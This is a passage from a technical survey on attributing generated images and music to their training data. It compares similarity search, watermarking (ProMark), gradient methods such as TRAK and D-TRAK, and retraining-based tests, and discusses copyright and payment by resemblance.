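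Another way to avoid the problem is to use pictures the model did not train on. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), a paper on brain scans, compares its metric with a method that sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the similarities between training and validation pictures. One in twenty of these similarities lies above the cut-off, even though the validation pictures can't be copies made by the model. We should therefore expect a few generated scans above it, and only a clear excess suggests copying.

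Small samples are another weakness. Tang and colleagues checked 50 pictures of each kind, and *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* checked 50 for each model and setting. If one in 100 generated pictures were a copy, a sample of 50 would contain none about 60 per cent of the time. Such a check can rule out frequent copying but not a rate as low as the 1 or 2 per cent found in Stable Diffusion.

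Even a perfect copy check would not measure influence in general, because finding no copies rules out only the most visible kind of influence. The 984 training pictures obviously had a large influence on the generated tyres, whether or not any of the tyres is a copy.

### Payment by resemblance

Stable Attribution, a website launched in February 2023, let users upload a picture made with Stable Diffusion and returned the most visually similar pictures from the public training data as its likely sources. The site's makers reasoned that the most similar training pictures were also the most influential. That assumption is reasonable for a near-copy of a distinctive photograph. Most generated pictures have no such original, but a similarity search always returns a closest match, so users see a list of sources even for those pictures.

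Some companies have connected attribution to payment. Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, advertises a system that pays the owners of those pictures according to their contribution to what the model generates. The system is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much its scores depend on resemblance or whether they predict the effect of removing someone's pictures from the training data. Licensing means that the owners have agreed to the use of their work, but it doesn't establish that they are paid in proportion to influence.

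The results of the copy searches suggest that if a company paid by resemblance, some payments would go to the wrong people. A hundred copies of one portrait would all score highly, so the payment could go to whichever websites had reposted it. A shop template would earn money for every shop that used it. Someone could also raise their share by uploading more versions of a popular picture, unless the company removed duplicates first.

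The Shapley value, from game theory, is an alternative way to assign credit that doesn't depend on resemblance. It credits each contributor with the average improvement in the result when that contributor joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose two agencies supply equally good photographs of red buses, and either collection is enough for the model to draw one. Removing either agency alone changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out influence of 0. If a good image of a bus is worth 1, the agency that joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the value of the image.

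Calculating this exactly requires a retrained model for every combination of contributors, which means more than a million models for 20 contributors. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) avoid the retraining in *SurrogateSHAP*. They keep the full model and simulate a smaller group of contributors by generating only from prompts associated with that group, such as the names of its artists. They then train a second, much simpler model on a sample of these simulations to predict the rest. In their tests, the method predicted the behaviour of retrained models better than earlier methods.

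The shortcut assumes that the model's response to a prompt would change little if the other contributors' pictures had been missing from training. That may be acceptable for measuring how much each artist adds to the quality or variety of a whole collection, as Lu and colleagues do. The assumption is much less suitable for deciding who influenced one picture of a bus, because it leaves out the effect of other people's photographs on that picture.

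### Likeness and access in copyright law

The legal question in a copyright dispute is whether someone copied protected expression, not whether the work had counterfactual influence. In the United States, owners who have no direct evidence of copying usually rely on showing that the other side had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. They also have to show that the similarity is substantial and concerns protected expression, such as the particular composition of a photograph. Copyright doesn't stop anyone from using ideas or general styles, or from independently creating a similar picture.

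Somepalli and colleagues designed their 2022 search with such disputes in mind. They looked for identical objects because these are likely to be the subject of legal claims, and left out similarities of style because these usually are not. A similarity metric suits this purpose because it can find the pairs of pictures that a lawyer should look at. However, an SSCD threshold cannot determine whether a similarity is substantial, which is a legal judgement.

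Three photographs of a red bus show how far the two questions can diverge:

| Photograph | Resembles the generated bus? | In the training set? | Effect of removing it | Possible claim over the generated picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 copies of the same photograph | Yes, almost exactly | Yes | Practically none | Yes |
| A lookalike that the developer never used | Yes, almost exactly | No | None | No, if the developer had no other access to it |
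| A wet road at night | No | Yes | Possibly large | Hardly |

Removing either of the first two photographs has practically no effect on the output, but the law may treat them in opposite ways. The owner of the duplicated photograph can object to its reproduction, and the developer can't argue in defence that 99 other copies would have produced the same result. The photographer of the wet road may have contributed more to the picture in the counterfactual sense, but has little to complain about if nothing recognisable from the photograph appears in it.

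Access is easiest to establish when the training set is public. Nasr and colleagues could trace the pictures they extracted from Stable Diffusion to their sources, and found that 35 per cent carried an explicit notice restricting use. Another 61 per cent had no explicit notice, though general copyright protection may still apply. When the training set is closed, the owner of a photograph may have only the resemblance as evidence, and a near-copy of a distinctive photograph is then also evidence that the developer had access to it.

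Developers also copy pictures when they assemble a training set, and courts may have to decide whether that copying was lawful even if the model never generates anything similar. Similarity and influence scores for a generated picture cannot settle that question, because it concerns what the developer did with the files.

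## Tests in which the influence is planted

Researchers can plant a known influence by changing a model's training in a controlled way, then generate images with the model and check whether an attribution method finds what they added. This gives them ground truth without retraining a large model from scratch. How much a good score means depends on how they planted the influence and which answers they count as correct.

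### Attribution by customization

In 2023, Wang and colleagues planted influence by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which means training the finished model a little further on new data. They used Custom Diffusion, a tool that teaches the model a new object or style from a handful of pictures. To teach it a particular bus, for example, the tool pairs a photograph of the bus, called the exemplar, with a caption that contains an invented word and the word "bus". After 125 training steps, the model generates pictures of that bus in new places and poses when a prompt contains the invented word.

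The researchers call this "add-one-in" training, the reverse of leave-one-out. The model without the exemplar is plain Stable Diffusion, which already exists, so they only have to train the one with the exemplar, which takes about six minutes.

The researchers made 6,930 models of objects, each from a single ImageNet photograph, and 11,362 models of styles, from an average of seven or eight pictures each. The styles came from Behance, a site where designers show their work, and from paintings by artists such as Cézanne and Botero. ChatGPT wrote some of the prompts, which put the object in a new situation or described a new scene in the chosen style. Other prompts followed a template, for example to show the object as a watercolour or a tattoo. The 18,292 models generated more than 4 million pictures.

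For each test picture, an attribution method ranks the exemplars together with a million random images from LAION, the web collection that Stable Diffusion trained on. The main score, Recall@10, is the share of the true exemplars that appear in the top ten. A random ranking would score about 0.00001.

Wang and colleagues compared six embeddings. Besides CLIP, DINO and SSCD, they tested MoCo, which also learns from images alone; ViT, a classifier trained on labelled pictures; and ALADIN, which compares artistic styles. They also tuned each embedding on part of the data, leaving the original network unchanged and learning two linear maps, one for training pictures and one for generated pictures. The tuning loss has the same form as CLIP's, with generated pictures and their exemplars in place of images and captions. A penalty keeps the maps close to rotations. Without it, the maps fitted their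 training examples too closely, and DINO's average score was 0.25, down from 0.38 before tuning.

The table gives Recall@10, averaged over four tests for objects and four for styles:

| Embedding | Objects, untuned | Objects, tuned | Styles, untuned | Styles, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ViT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| MoCo | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
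| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| SSCD | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ALADIN | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

SSCD does poorly because the generated pictures are rarely copies of the exemplar. ALADIN has no advantage even on styles. DINO, ViT and MoCo do best on objects, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because all three trained on ImageNet, where the object exemplars come from. DINO's lead over CLIP may therefore be partly due to the choice of exemplars. That choice also affects how high the scores are. With ChatGPT's prompts, DINO found 85 per cent of the exemplars in one set of ImageNet categories and 47 per cent in another.

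The low scores are more informative than the high ones. Fine-tuning makes the influence about as strong as it can be, yet no untuned embedding ranked even a quarter of the style exemplars in its top ten. An embedding that misses such a strong influence is unlikely to detect the weaker influence of a single image in ordinary training.

### Why the answer key favours similarity

A high score is harder to interpret, because the exemplar is used very differently from an ordinary training image. Each LAION image was one of roughly a billion in Stable Diffusion's training data. In fine-tuning, every step uses the exemplar or one of a few images in the same style, and the prompt then includes its name.

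Wang and colleagues also selected for resemblance when they built the benchmark. They removed ImageNet categories by hand if Custom Diffusion's pictures did not match the exemplar faithfully, and kept 693 of the 1,000. This was a sensible way to make sure the fine-tuning had worked, but it means the benchmark's ground truth contains mostly influence that people can see, which is the kind similarity search is best at finding. The other candidates in the ranking are random web images, so few of them look much like the exemplar. A full training set would contain far more lookalikes.

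Recall depends heavily on visible resemblance. On the object models, DINO's Recall@10 was 0.66 for ChatGPT's prompts, which mostly produce realistic pictures, and 0.45 for prompts that asked for another medium. CLIP's fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The models and exemplars were the same for both sets of prompts, but a watercolour of a bus looks less like a photograph of that bus than a realistic picture does.

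Some of those misses may not be mistakes, because the answer key counts only the exemplar as correct, while the watercolours in LAION presumably also contributed to a generated watercolour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that either charcoal drawings or photographs of birds would be reasonable attributions for a charcoal picture of a bird. They call the answer key noisy but argue that it is still useful in aggregate, because fine-tuning guarantees that the exemplar has extra influence.

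A control tested whether tuning an embedding requires planted influence. A captioning program described real pictures from the benchmark, and Stable Diffusion, without fine-tuning, generated new pictures from the descriptions. The new pictures showed the same kind of thing as the real ones, but no exemplar had influenced them. Tuning CLIP on these pairs of real and generated pictures raised its average Recall@10 from 0.271 to 0.359. An equal number of pairs with planted influence raised it to 0.363. For DINO, the score rose from 0.376 to 0.393 without planted influence and to 0.406 with it.

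Wang and colleagues point out that the planted data did better in both cases. But the margin is small, especially for CLIP, where 96 per cent of the gain came without any planted influence. Apparently, the embeddings mostly learned from tuning how to match a generated picture to a real one with the same content.

A more recent result on the same benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned embeddings on the exemplars and generated pictures without using any information about which belong together. Their method also fits one linear map for each kind of picture, but it chooses the maps so that the entries of an embedding become statistically independent of one another. Both maps initially leave the embedding unchanged and stay close to rotations, so that each entry keeps roughly the same meaning for both kinds of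 picture.

With DINO, this method reached an average Recall@5 of 0.386, compared with 0.345 for the untuned embedding and 0.379 for the version tuned on the answer key. It also scored higher with ViT, at 0.375 against 0.363. With CLIP and SSCD, it scored lower than the version tuned on the answer key.

Liu and colleagues blame the benchmark for the supervised version's weak results. They show one exemplar with twenty pictures generated from it, many of which are ambiguous or hardly resemble it, and argue that such pairs are misleading training data. That may be right, but a pair without visible resemblance is noise only if the exemplar had little influence on the picture. If the influence was substantial, the pair shows what similarity search misses. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it records which exemplar a model trained on, not how much the exemplar changed each picture.

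### From one exemplar to ordinary training

To address the possible objection that a single exemplar is a special case, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 random photographs from MS-COCO. Each photograph has several captions, so they could train with one and generate images from the others. They then checked whether the embeddings that did well on the main benchmark also did well at finding these photographs among the LAION images.

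The two sets of scores were strongly correlated for up to 100 photographs, with a correlation of 0.85 for one photograph, 0.89 for ten and 0.79 for 100. With 1,000 photographs, it fell to 0.10. The scores were also very low for the larger sets. No embedding retrieved much more than 5 per cent of the photographs in a set of ten, or 1 per cent in a set of 100.

The results for small sets reasonably answer the objection, since the photographs were unrelated and were not tied to an invented word. But 1,000 pictures is still a tiny training set, and at that size the benchmark hardly predicted which embedding would do best. The low recall is also hard to interpret, because all 1,000 photographs count as equally correct answers, even though a picture generated from one photograph's caption may be influenced very little by the other 999.

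In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that their approach of tuning embeddings on planted influence had shown limited generalisation to ordinary large-scale training, and they tested the tuned embeddings by leave-k-out retraining. Removing the 500 pictures that an embedding ranked highest for a generated image raised the loss on that image by 0.0042 for untuned CLIP and 0.0044 for tuned CLIP, a difference about as large as the uncertainty. For DINO, the increase was 0.0048 with or without tuning. Removing random pictures raised the loss by 0.0035. Tuning had improved CLIP's benchmark score by about a third, but it made little or no difference to the retraining results. DINO beat CLIP on both the benchmark and the retraining test.

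Wang and colleagues nevertheless defended the benchmark as the only practical way to evaluate attribution for large text-to-image models. They tested their new unlearning-based method on part of it, using 20 models and 400 generated pictures. The method matched the tuned embeddings on objects and clearly beat them on styles, even though the embeddings had been trained on data from the benchmark. They explained that a similarity search can confuse pictures that share the query's subject with pictures that share its style, while a method with access to the model can trace the influence more directly. Other methods can therefore outperform similarity search despite the benchmark's bias towards similarity, at least where resemblance is a poor guide to influence.

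In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding to reproduce the rankings of an unlearning-based method and no longer used planted exemplars for tuning. They checked the result by retraining.

The 2023 work also turned similarity into percentages, which need particular care. If sᵢ is the similarity of training picture i to the query and s₀ is the highest similarity in the collection, then

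score of picture i = max(exp[(sᵢ − s₀) / τ] − λ, 0)

percentage of picture i = score of picture i / Σ over all training pictures (score)

Here τ sets how quickly the score falls as similarity decreases, and λ removes pictures with low scores. With τ = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, three pictures with similarities of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 have scores of 0.90, 0.27 and 0, so they receive 77, 23 and 0 per cent.

Wang and colleagues fitted τ and λ to the planted data, where the exemplars get all the credit by definition. On the benchmark, a percentage therefore estimates how likely a picture is to be an exemplar. They also applied the formula to ordinary Stable Diffusion images, which have no exemplar. Those percentages add up to 100, but the fitting doesn't show that they are shares of influence.

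### Watermarks in the training pictures

Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024), in *ProMark*, planted invisible marks instead of exemplars. They argue that similarity does not show whether particular training data was responsible for a picture, and that a similarity search can even return close matches the model never trained on. A watermark should avoid the second problem, because a lookalike from outside the training set doesn't carry one. The method has four steps:

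1. Divide the training pictures into groups, such as artists or kinds of object, and give each group its own sequence of 160 bits.
2. Convert each sequence into a faint noise pattern W and add it to every picture in the group, so that marked picture = picture + m × W, where m sets the strength.
3. Train the diffusion model on the marked pictures with an additional loss. A separate decoder reads the bits from the model's denoised pictures, and the loss penalises bits that differ from the group's sequence.
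4. Read the bits in a newly generated picture and attribute it to the group whose sequence matches best.

At full strength, the marks left visible flaws, so the researchers mostly used a strength of 30 per cent. They tested the method on pictures they had kept out of training. They marked each one, partly covered it with noise, let the model restore it and read the bits from the result. CLIP and SSCD had to find the right group by similarity:

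| Groups | ProMark | CLIP | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stock image templates | 100% | 76% | 99.6% |
| 10 kinds of scene | 95% | 87% | 73% |
| 23 artists | 97% | 78% | 70% |
| 28 artistic styles | 98% | 61% | 50% |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 83% | 60% | 37% |

ProMark also worked on new pictures. When a model generated pictures of requested ImageNet categories, the mark matched the request 87 per cent of the time, while CLIP found the right category 41 per cent of the time. The comparison is uneven, because the extra loss trains ProMark on these categories and CLIP had no such training. ProMark's accuracy was still 82 per cent with 65,536 groups of only 24 pictures each, which shows that a generator can learn to write a very large number of different marks.

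A mark may not reveal influence. Asnani and colleagues reason that if a group's mark appears in a generated picture, the model relied on that group to make it. But marked training pictures rarely leave their marks in the output on their own. Without the extra loss that trains the model to add them, accuracy dropped from 100 to 2 per cent.

In a second experiment, Asnani and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with a model that receives the category as an input, to rule out that the mark had simply survived from the test picture. Accuracy was 95.6 per cent when the test pictures carried the right mark, 94.3 per cent when they carried none, and 94.0 per cent when they carried another category's mark. As they conclude, the model evidently adds the mark itself. But it adds the mark that belongs to the content, even when the test picture carries a different one, so in effect it labels its output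 with a category.

Such a model would put the bus group's mark in a generated picture of a red bus on a wet street. The photographs of wet roads could have had a large influence on the same picture without leaving any mark. If two agencies had supplied indistinguishable photographs of buses, the content would not determine which agency's mark appeared. The groups in the experiments differed visibly in subject, style or design, so the results don't cover this case.

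ProMark has one advantage over similarity search. A model can learn to produce a group's mark only from marked pictures, so a mark in the output is good evidence that the group was in the training data. The mark doesn't show how the output would change if the developer removed the group, or which of the group's pictures mattered.

The marks also have to be in the pictures before the model trains on them. A developer can fine-tune an existing model on marked pictures, as Asnani and colleagues did in one experiment, but this can't reveal the sources of images the model generated earlier. Asnani and colleagues leave open how to add new groups later, but they did extend the method to two groups per picture by marking the left and right halves separately. With the marks at 30 per cent strength, ProMark identified both the medium and the subject of an artwork 85 per cent of the time.

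### Checks by origin

The simplest answer key is the dataset each training picture came from. In *DMin*, Lin, Lao and Zhao (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models on 9,288 captioned pictures from six datasets, including flowers, boxes of Lego and cards from the game Magic: The Gathering. They then generated pictures from held-out captions. If the prompt asks for a Magic card, they expect the most influential training pictures to be Magic cards. They score each method by its detection rate, the share of its top results that come from the expected dataset. They chose this check because their models were too large to retrain repeatedly.

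DMin, the gradient-based method they were testing, compresses the gradients for one training picture from 37 gigabytes to as little as 80 kilobytes. The table shows its detection rate for the top five results on their largest model, next to each dataset's share of the training pictures, which is the rate to expect from random selection:

| Dataset | Training pictures | Random selection | SSIM | DMin |
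|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 162 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Lego boxes | 40 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Magic cards | 1,541 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

A very low detection rate would be a warning sign, since a generated Magic card is unlikely to depend mainly on photographs of flowers. The check therefore helps show whether heavy compression has destroyed the information in the gradients. But a method can easily achieve a high rate without measuring influence. A program that read the prompt and returned five random Magic cards from the 1,541 in the training set would score 1.0, even if those five had no noticeable effect.

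The expected dataset may not be the main source of a generated image. Stable Diffusion could already draw flowers before Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the original training may have influenced a generated flower more than any of the 162 new pictures did. Their assumption is more plausible for Magic cards because the layout is unusual.

CLIP search scored exactly 0 for flowers and Lego boxes on all three models, even among the top 100 results. Random selection would put one or two flowers among 100 pictures, and CLIP is good at recognising flowers. An error in the comparison with CLIP seems more likely than such a complete failure, so these figures are weak evidence about similarity search.

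Origin checks can also penalise a method for finding influence outside the expected category. On a model that generates handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.80 for DMin and 0.13 for D-TRAK, where chance would give about 0.10. In the regeneration tests on CIFAR-10, however, D-TRAK beat similarity search even though it returned boats, aircraft and a dog for a generated car. A category check would have counted those images as errors without testing whether the generated car depended on them. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the datasets and implementations differ.

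## Similarity search tested by retraining

When researchers plant the influence themselves, they know the correct attribution in advance. To test similarity search on an ordinarily trained model, they have to remove images, retrain and observe what changes. Some studies remove random halves of the training set and check whether a method's scores predict the results. Others remove the top-ranked images or whole groups of images. Similarity search does badly in the first kind of test and often quite well in the others.

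### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, compute it for one generated picture in four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its loss on the picture. To reduce noise, average over three training runs.
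3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the images in it.
4. Rank the subsets by loss and by predicted loss, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

If d is the difference between a subset's two ranks, the correlation is

LDS = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [M × (M² − 1)]

It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

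Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a red bus (A and B), a white van (C) and a wet road (D). Their similarities to a generated bus are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. A researcher trains on four subsets of two images each. A high sum predicts a low loss, so rank 1 is the highest sum or the lowest loss:

| Subset | Sum of similarities | Predicted rank | Loss on the generated bus | Actual rank |
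|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 | 1 | 0.30 | 3 |
| A and C | 1.3 | 2 | 0.22 | 1 |
| B and D | 1.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 |
| C and D | 0.6 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the LDS is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

The prediction fails because the second bus adds little to the first. No other scores could have reached an LDS of 1 either. Ranking A and C above A and B requires a higher score for the van than for the second bus. Ranking B and D above A and B requires a higher score for the road than for the first bus. But then the van and the road together would rank above the two buses, when in fact they did worst. LDS assumes that influences add up, which isn't true here. Wang and colleagues decided against LDS in 2024 because this assumption doesn't hold for similarity search or for their own unlearning-based method.

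Random subsets also differ from the removals that most people care about. In a collection of 100,000 street photographs with 6,000 red buses, a random half almost always contains between 2,900 and 3,100 of the buses. The test therefore compares models that were all trained on many photographs of buses, and doesn't measure the effect of removing all of them.

The sums also include every image in the subset, not only the top of the ranking, so a similarity search can have a low LDS even when its top matches are good. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 images determine the loss, and that a similarity search scores all 500 at 0.3 above the average. The other 49,500 have no influence, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The search ranks the right 500 images at the top, but its LDS would be only about 0.5, because the other images contribute more to the variation in the sums than those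 500 do.

### Low scores for pixels and CLIP

Zheng and colleagues computed LDS for small diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 images from two of its classes. They also used versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings in two or five styles. Their similarity searches compared raw pixels or CLIP embeddings. Among the gradient-based methods were TRAK, which uses the gradient of the training loss, and D-TRAK, which replaces that loss with the squared size of the network's output. Both average over a number of noise levels. The table gives the average LDS for generated pictures:

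| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | Two painting styles | Five painting styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Gradient similarity, 100 noise levels | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.107 | 0.082 |
| TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.088 |
| TRAK, 100 noise levels | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| D-TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.242 | 0.216 |
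| D-TRAK, 100 noise levels | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |

CLIP similarity was almost useless for predicting the effect of random removals on CIFAR-10. It did better on paintings, perhaps because they are larger images and differ in style, but still much worse than D-TRAK.

Methods that use the model did not always score well, however. Gradient similarity, which takes the cosine between the gradients of two images, did no better than CLIP on the CIFAR models. With only 10 noise levels, TRAK did about as badly as pixel similarity. D-TRAK's success is hard to interpret, since Zheng and colleagues describe its central choice as theoretically unjustified and cannot explain why it works.

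The patch-level method of Zhao and colleagues is a similarity search that scores much higher than CLIP, without using the generator. It compares small patches and converts their distances into the weights of the ideal local denoiser. In a test with 64 random halves of each training set and 192 trained models per dataset, it reached an LDS of 0.159 on CIFAR-2, 0.074 on CIFAR-10 and 0.139 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. CLIP reached 0.040, 0.017 and 0.030.

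Zhao and colleagues conclude that their patch method comes close to gradient-based attribution, but they compare it with D-TRAK at 10 noise levels, where D-TRAK scored 0.188 on CIFAR-2 and 0.111 on CIFAR-10. At 100 noise levels, D-TRAK's lead over the patch method is two to three times as large. Developing the patch method also required retrained models, because Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes that gave the highest LDS on held-out images. They then used the same sizes for generated images. Someone with a different kind of training set might have to repeat that search.

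Part of the improvement over CLIP could come from the form of the scores. The patch weights fall exponentially with distance, so most unrelated images get almost no weight and add little noise to the sums. Raw CLIP similarities do not suppress unrelated images in this way. But the patch method also beat CLIP in a test that depended only on the top of the ranking. Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-ranked images for each of 60 generated pictures, retrained, and generated again from the same noise. The median pixel distance between the old and new pictures was 8.43 on CIFAR-2 and 14.38 on CelebA, against 6.68 and 10.30 for CLIP search. D-TRAK's medians were 7.68 and 13.18. It was slightly ahead of the patch method when the change was measured with CLIP instead, so the two were about equal overall.

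### The same test with music

In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison for music. They fine-tuned a model on 28,000 transcribed excerpts of pop songs and generated 500 new pieces. The model produces notes one after another, so it is not a diffusion model. They then removed random subsets of the excerpts, retrained the model, and correlated the actual changes in its probability of generating each piece with the changes that various scores predicted.

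Three measures of musical similarity had correlations of 0.014, 0.016 and 0.068. Two gradient-based methods, TRAK and LoGra, had correlations of 0.366 and 0.410. The gap is even wider than on images.

Deng and colleagues ranked the training pieces by their average LoGra score and found that the few with the highest estimated influence were much more similar to the generated music than the rest. The pieces with the most negative estimated influence were also more similar than average. This fits the finding of Georgiev and colleagues that some training images that resemble the final image steer a diffusion model away from it. A similarity search would return both kinds together. People's similarity ratings in a listening test followed the same pattern, so the computer measures were not simply missing something that listeners would have heard.

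Deng and colleagues then selected training pieces with high estimated influence on a generated piece but low similarity to it. Retraining without them made the model markedly worse at predicting the generated piece, while removing random pieces had a smaller effect. The experiment shows that some influential pieces do not clearly resemble the output, but it does not measure how common they are.

### When single images stop mattering

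Retraining on random subsets measures one image's influence only indirectly. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Zheng Dai and David Gifford (2024) remove each image separately without retraining each time. They build a generator from many small diffusion models and average the models' noise estimates at every step. They train a different combination of these models on each image. To remove an image, they switch off every model that trained on it and generate again from the same noise.

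With four models, for example, six images can each be used to train a different pair. If image 1 is used for models 1 and 2, switching these off leaves models 3 and 4. Each of the other images was used to train at least one of the remaining models, so only image 1 is removed. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of models. There are 705,432 ways to choose eleven models from 22, enough to give every image in a large dataset its own combination. This method removes an image exactly, although the generator is unusual.

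Dai and Gifford first compared this procedure with true retraining on 384 small images of digits or clothing. They trained 385 models, one on all the images and 384 that each left out one image, with the same starting parameters and batches. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images with the smallest pixel distance and the eight whose removal changed the picture most. The two lists shared at least one image for 283 pictures, compared with about 159 expected by chance. With ablation instead of retraining, they did so for 272. Pixel similarity was therefore only a weak guide to influence, even with a few hundred training images.

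They then built 23 generators with training sets from 256 to more than 160,000 images and, for up to 100 pictures from each generator, computed the effect of every possible removal. In some sets, each removal took out all the pictures of one celebrity or all the works of one artist. With small training sets, removing the closest match usually changed the picture more than most other removals did. As the sets grew, the rank of its effect among all the removals became increasingly random. In a generator trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, removing a training image almost identical to the generated digit made no visible difference.

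Dai and Gifford also checked the reverse, whether the most influential images resembled the output. They usually did for small training sets, but less often as the sets grew. To search whole training sets, Dai and Gifford used a fast linear approximation to ablation, which favours similar images. In the test with 384 images, its top eight overlapped with the eight most similar images for 838 of the 1,024 pictures, against 272 for exact ablation. The resemblance they found in small training sets may therefore be partly an effect of the approximation.

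The exact removals also have a weakness, because switching off half of the models changes the output even if the missing image had no influence. In an earlier experiment in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) used seven models and seven classes of digits. Removing a generated digit's own class changed the digit's class 93 per cent of the time, but removing another class also changed it 43 per cent of the time. They could not tell how much of the 43 per cent came from the missing data and how much from having fewer models. With thousands of training images, the influence of one image may be so small that the choice of models hides it. The random positions of the closest matches therefore don't prove that similarity and influence are unrelated.

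But the effect of every removal also shrank as the training sets grew, which is harder to dismiss. For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that any single removal caused. They call a picture unattributable if this change is zero, and no method can find the training image responsible for such a picture, because there isn't one. In a generator of black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed the same, pixel for pixel, whichever of 190 groups of training images was missing. As the training sets grew, more pictures came close to being unattributable.

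### Removing the top of the ranking

Users of similarity search usually look at the top matches, so a fairer test removes those. Wang and colleagues carried out the largest test of this kind in 2024 on a model trained on the 118,287 photographs of MS-COCO. For each of 110 generated pictures and each method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked photographs and retrained from scratch. This took 330 trained models per method. The table gives the increase in the loss on the generated picture, in thousandths:

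| Method | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pixel similarity | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| DINOv2 similarity | 3.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| CLIP similarity | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning-based method | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

Removing random photographs raises the loss by 3.5, however many are removed. Most of that rise probably comes from comparing a retrained model with the model that made the picture, so the useful figure is the increase beyond 3.5. When 4,000 photographs are removed, this increase is 4.6 for DINO search and 6.3 for the unlearning-based method, the best method. DINO search therefore achieved 73 per cent of the best method's effect without using the generator. CLIP search achieved 46 per cent and pixel similarity 8 per cent.

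This is good evidence that the top matches of a suitable similarity search contain influential images. Wang and colleagues retrained on real photographs, without planting anything, and the differences between DINO and random removal are many times the standard error. The test doesn't show how many of the 4,000 photographs mattered, and it uses a small model by current standards. Liu and colleagues and Serrà and colleagues also compare their methods with similarity searches in their regeneration tests.

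When Wang and colleagues compared the regenerated pictures themselves, the ranking of the methods depended on the measure. With 4,000 photographs removed, the methods practically tied on average CLIP similarity to the original, at 0.63 for DINO search and 0.64 for both D-TRAK and the unlearning-based method. D-TRAK was clearly ahead on squared pixel difference, at 0.078 against 0.059 for DINO and 0.061 for the unlearning-based method.

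### Whole groups

Removing a whole group goes further, since it leaves few substitutes in the training set. Murata and colleagues tested several methods against models that were each retrained without one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For each of 2,048 generated pictures, they identified the class whose removal most reduced a lower bound on the picture's log-probability, then checked whether each method ranked that class first.

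CLIP search, here the average similarity to all images in a class, identified the right class 66.2 per cent of the time. D-TRAK was right 60.9 per cent of the time and TRAK 11.8 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected by chance. These gradient-based methods score single images, so Murata and colleagues had to combine the scores for each class, which they argue misses the interactions between images. But DAS, another method of this kind, was right 71.6 per cent of the time.

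The paper's own method, GUDA, reached 72.7 per cent. It starts with the full model and uses further training to remove the influence of one class at a time. For example, when the model receives a noisy image of a horse, this training pushes its estimate towards similar images from other classes, roughly as if it had never been trained on horses. GUDA then measures how much the lower bound for the generated picture falls. The calculation took about two hours, compared with 208 hours for retraining and less than a minute for CLIP search. GUDA has an advantage in this comparison because it computes the same quantity as the reference, but with an approximate model.

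Identifying the most influential artistic style was harder. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 styles and tested 16 of them with 320 generated pictures. CLIP identified the most influential style 33.8 per cent of the time and GUDA 45.6 per cent, while chance would give about 6 per cent. CLIP search is therefore useful for groups, but it misses the most influential style about two thirds of the time. The reference models also started from a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on many other pictures, so the test measures only the influence of the fine-tuning data.

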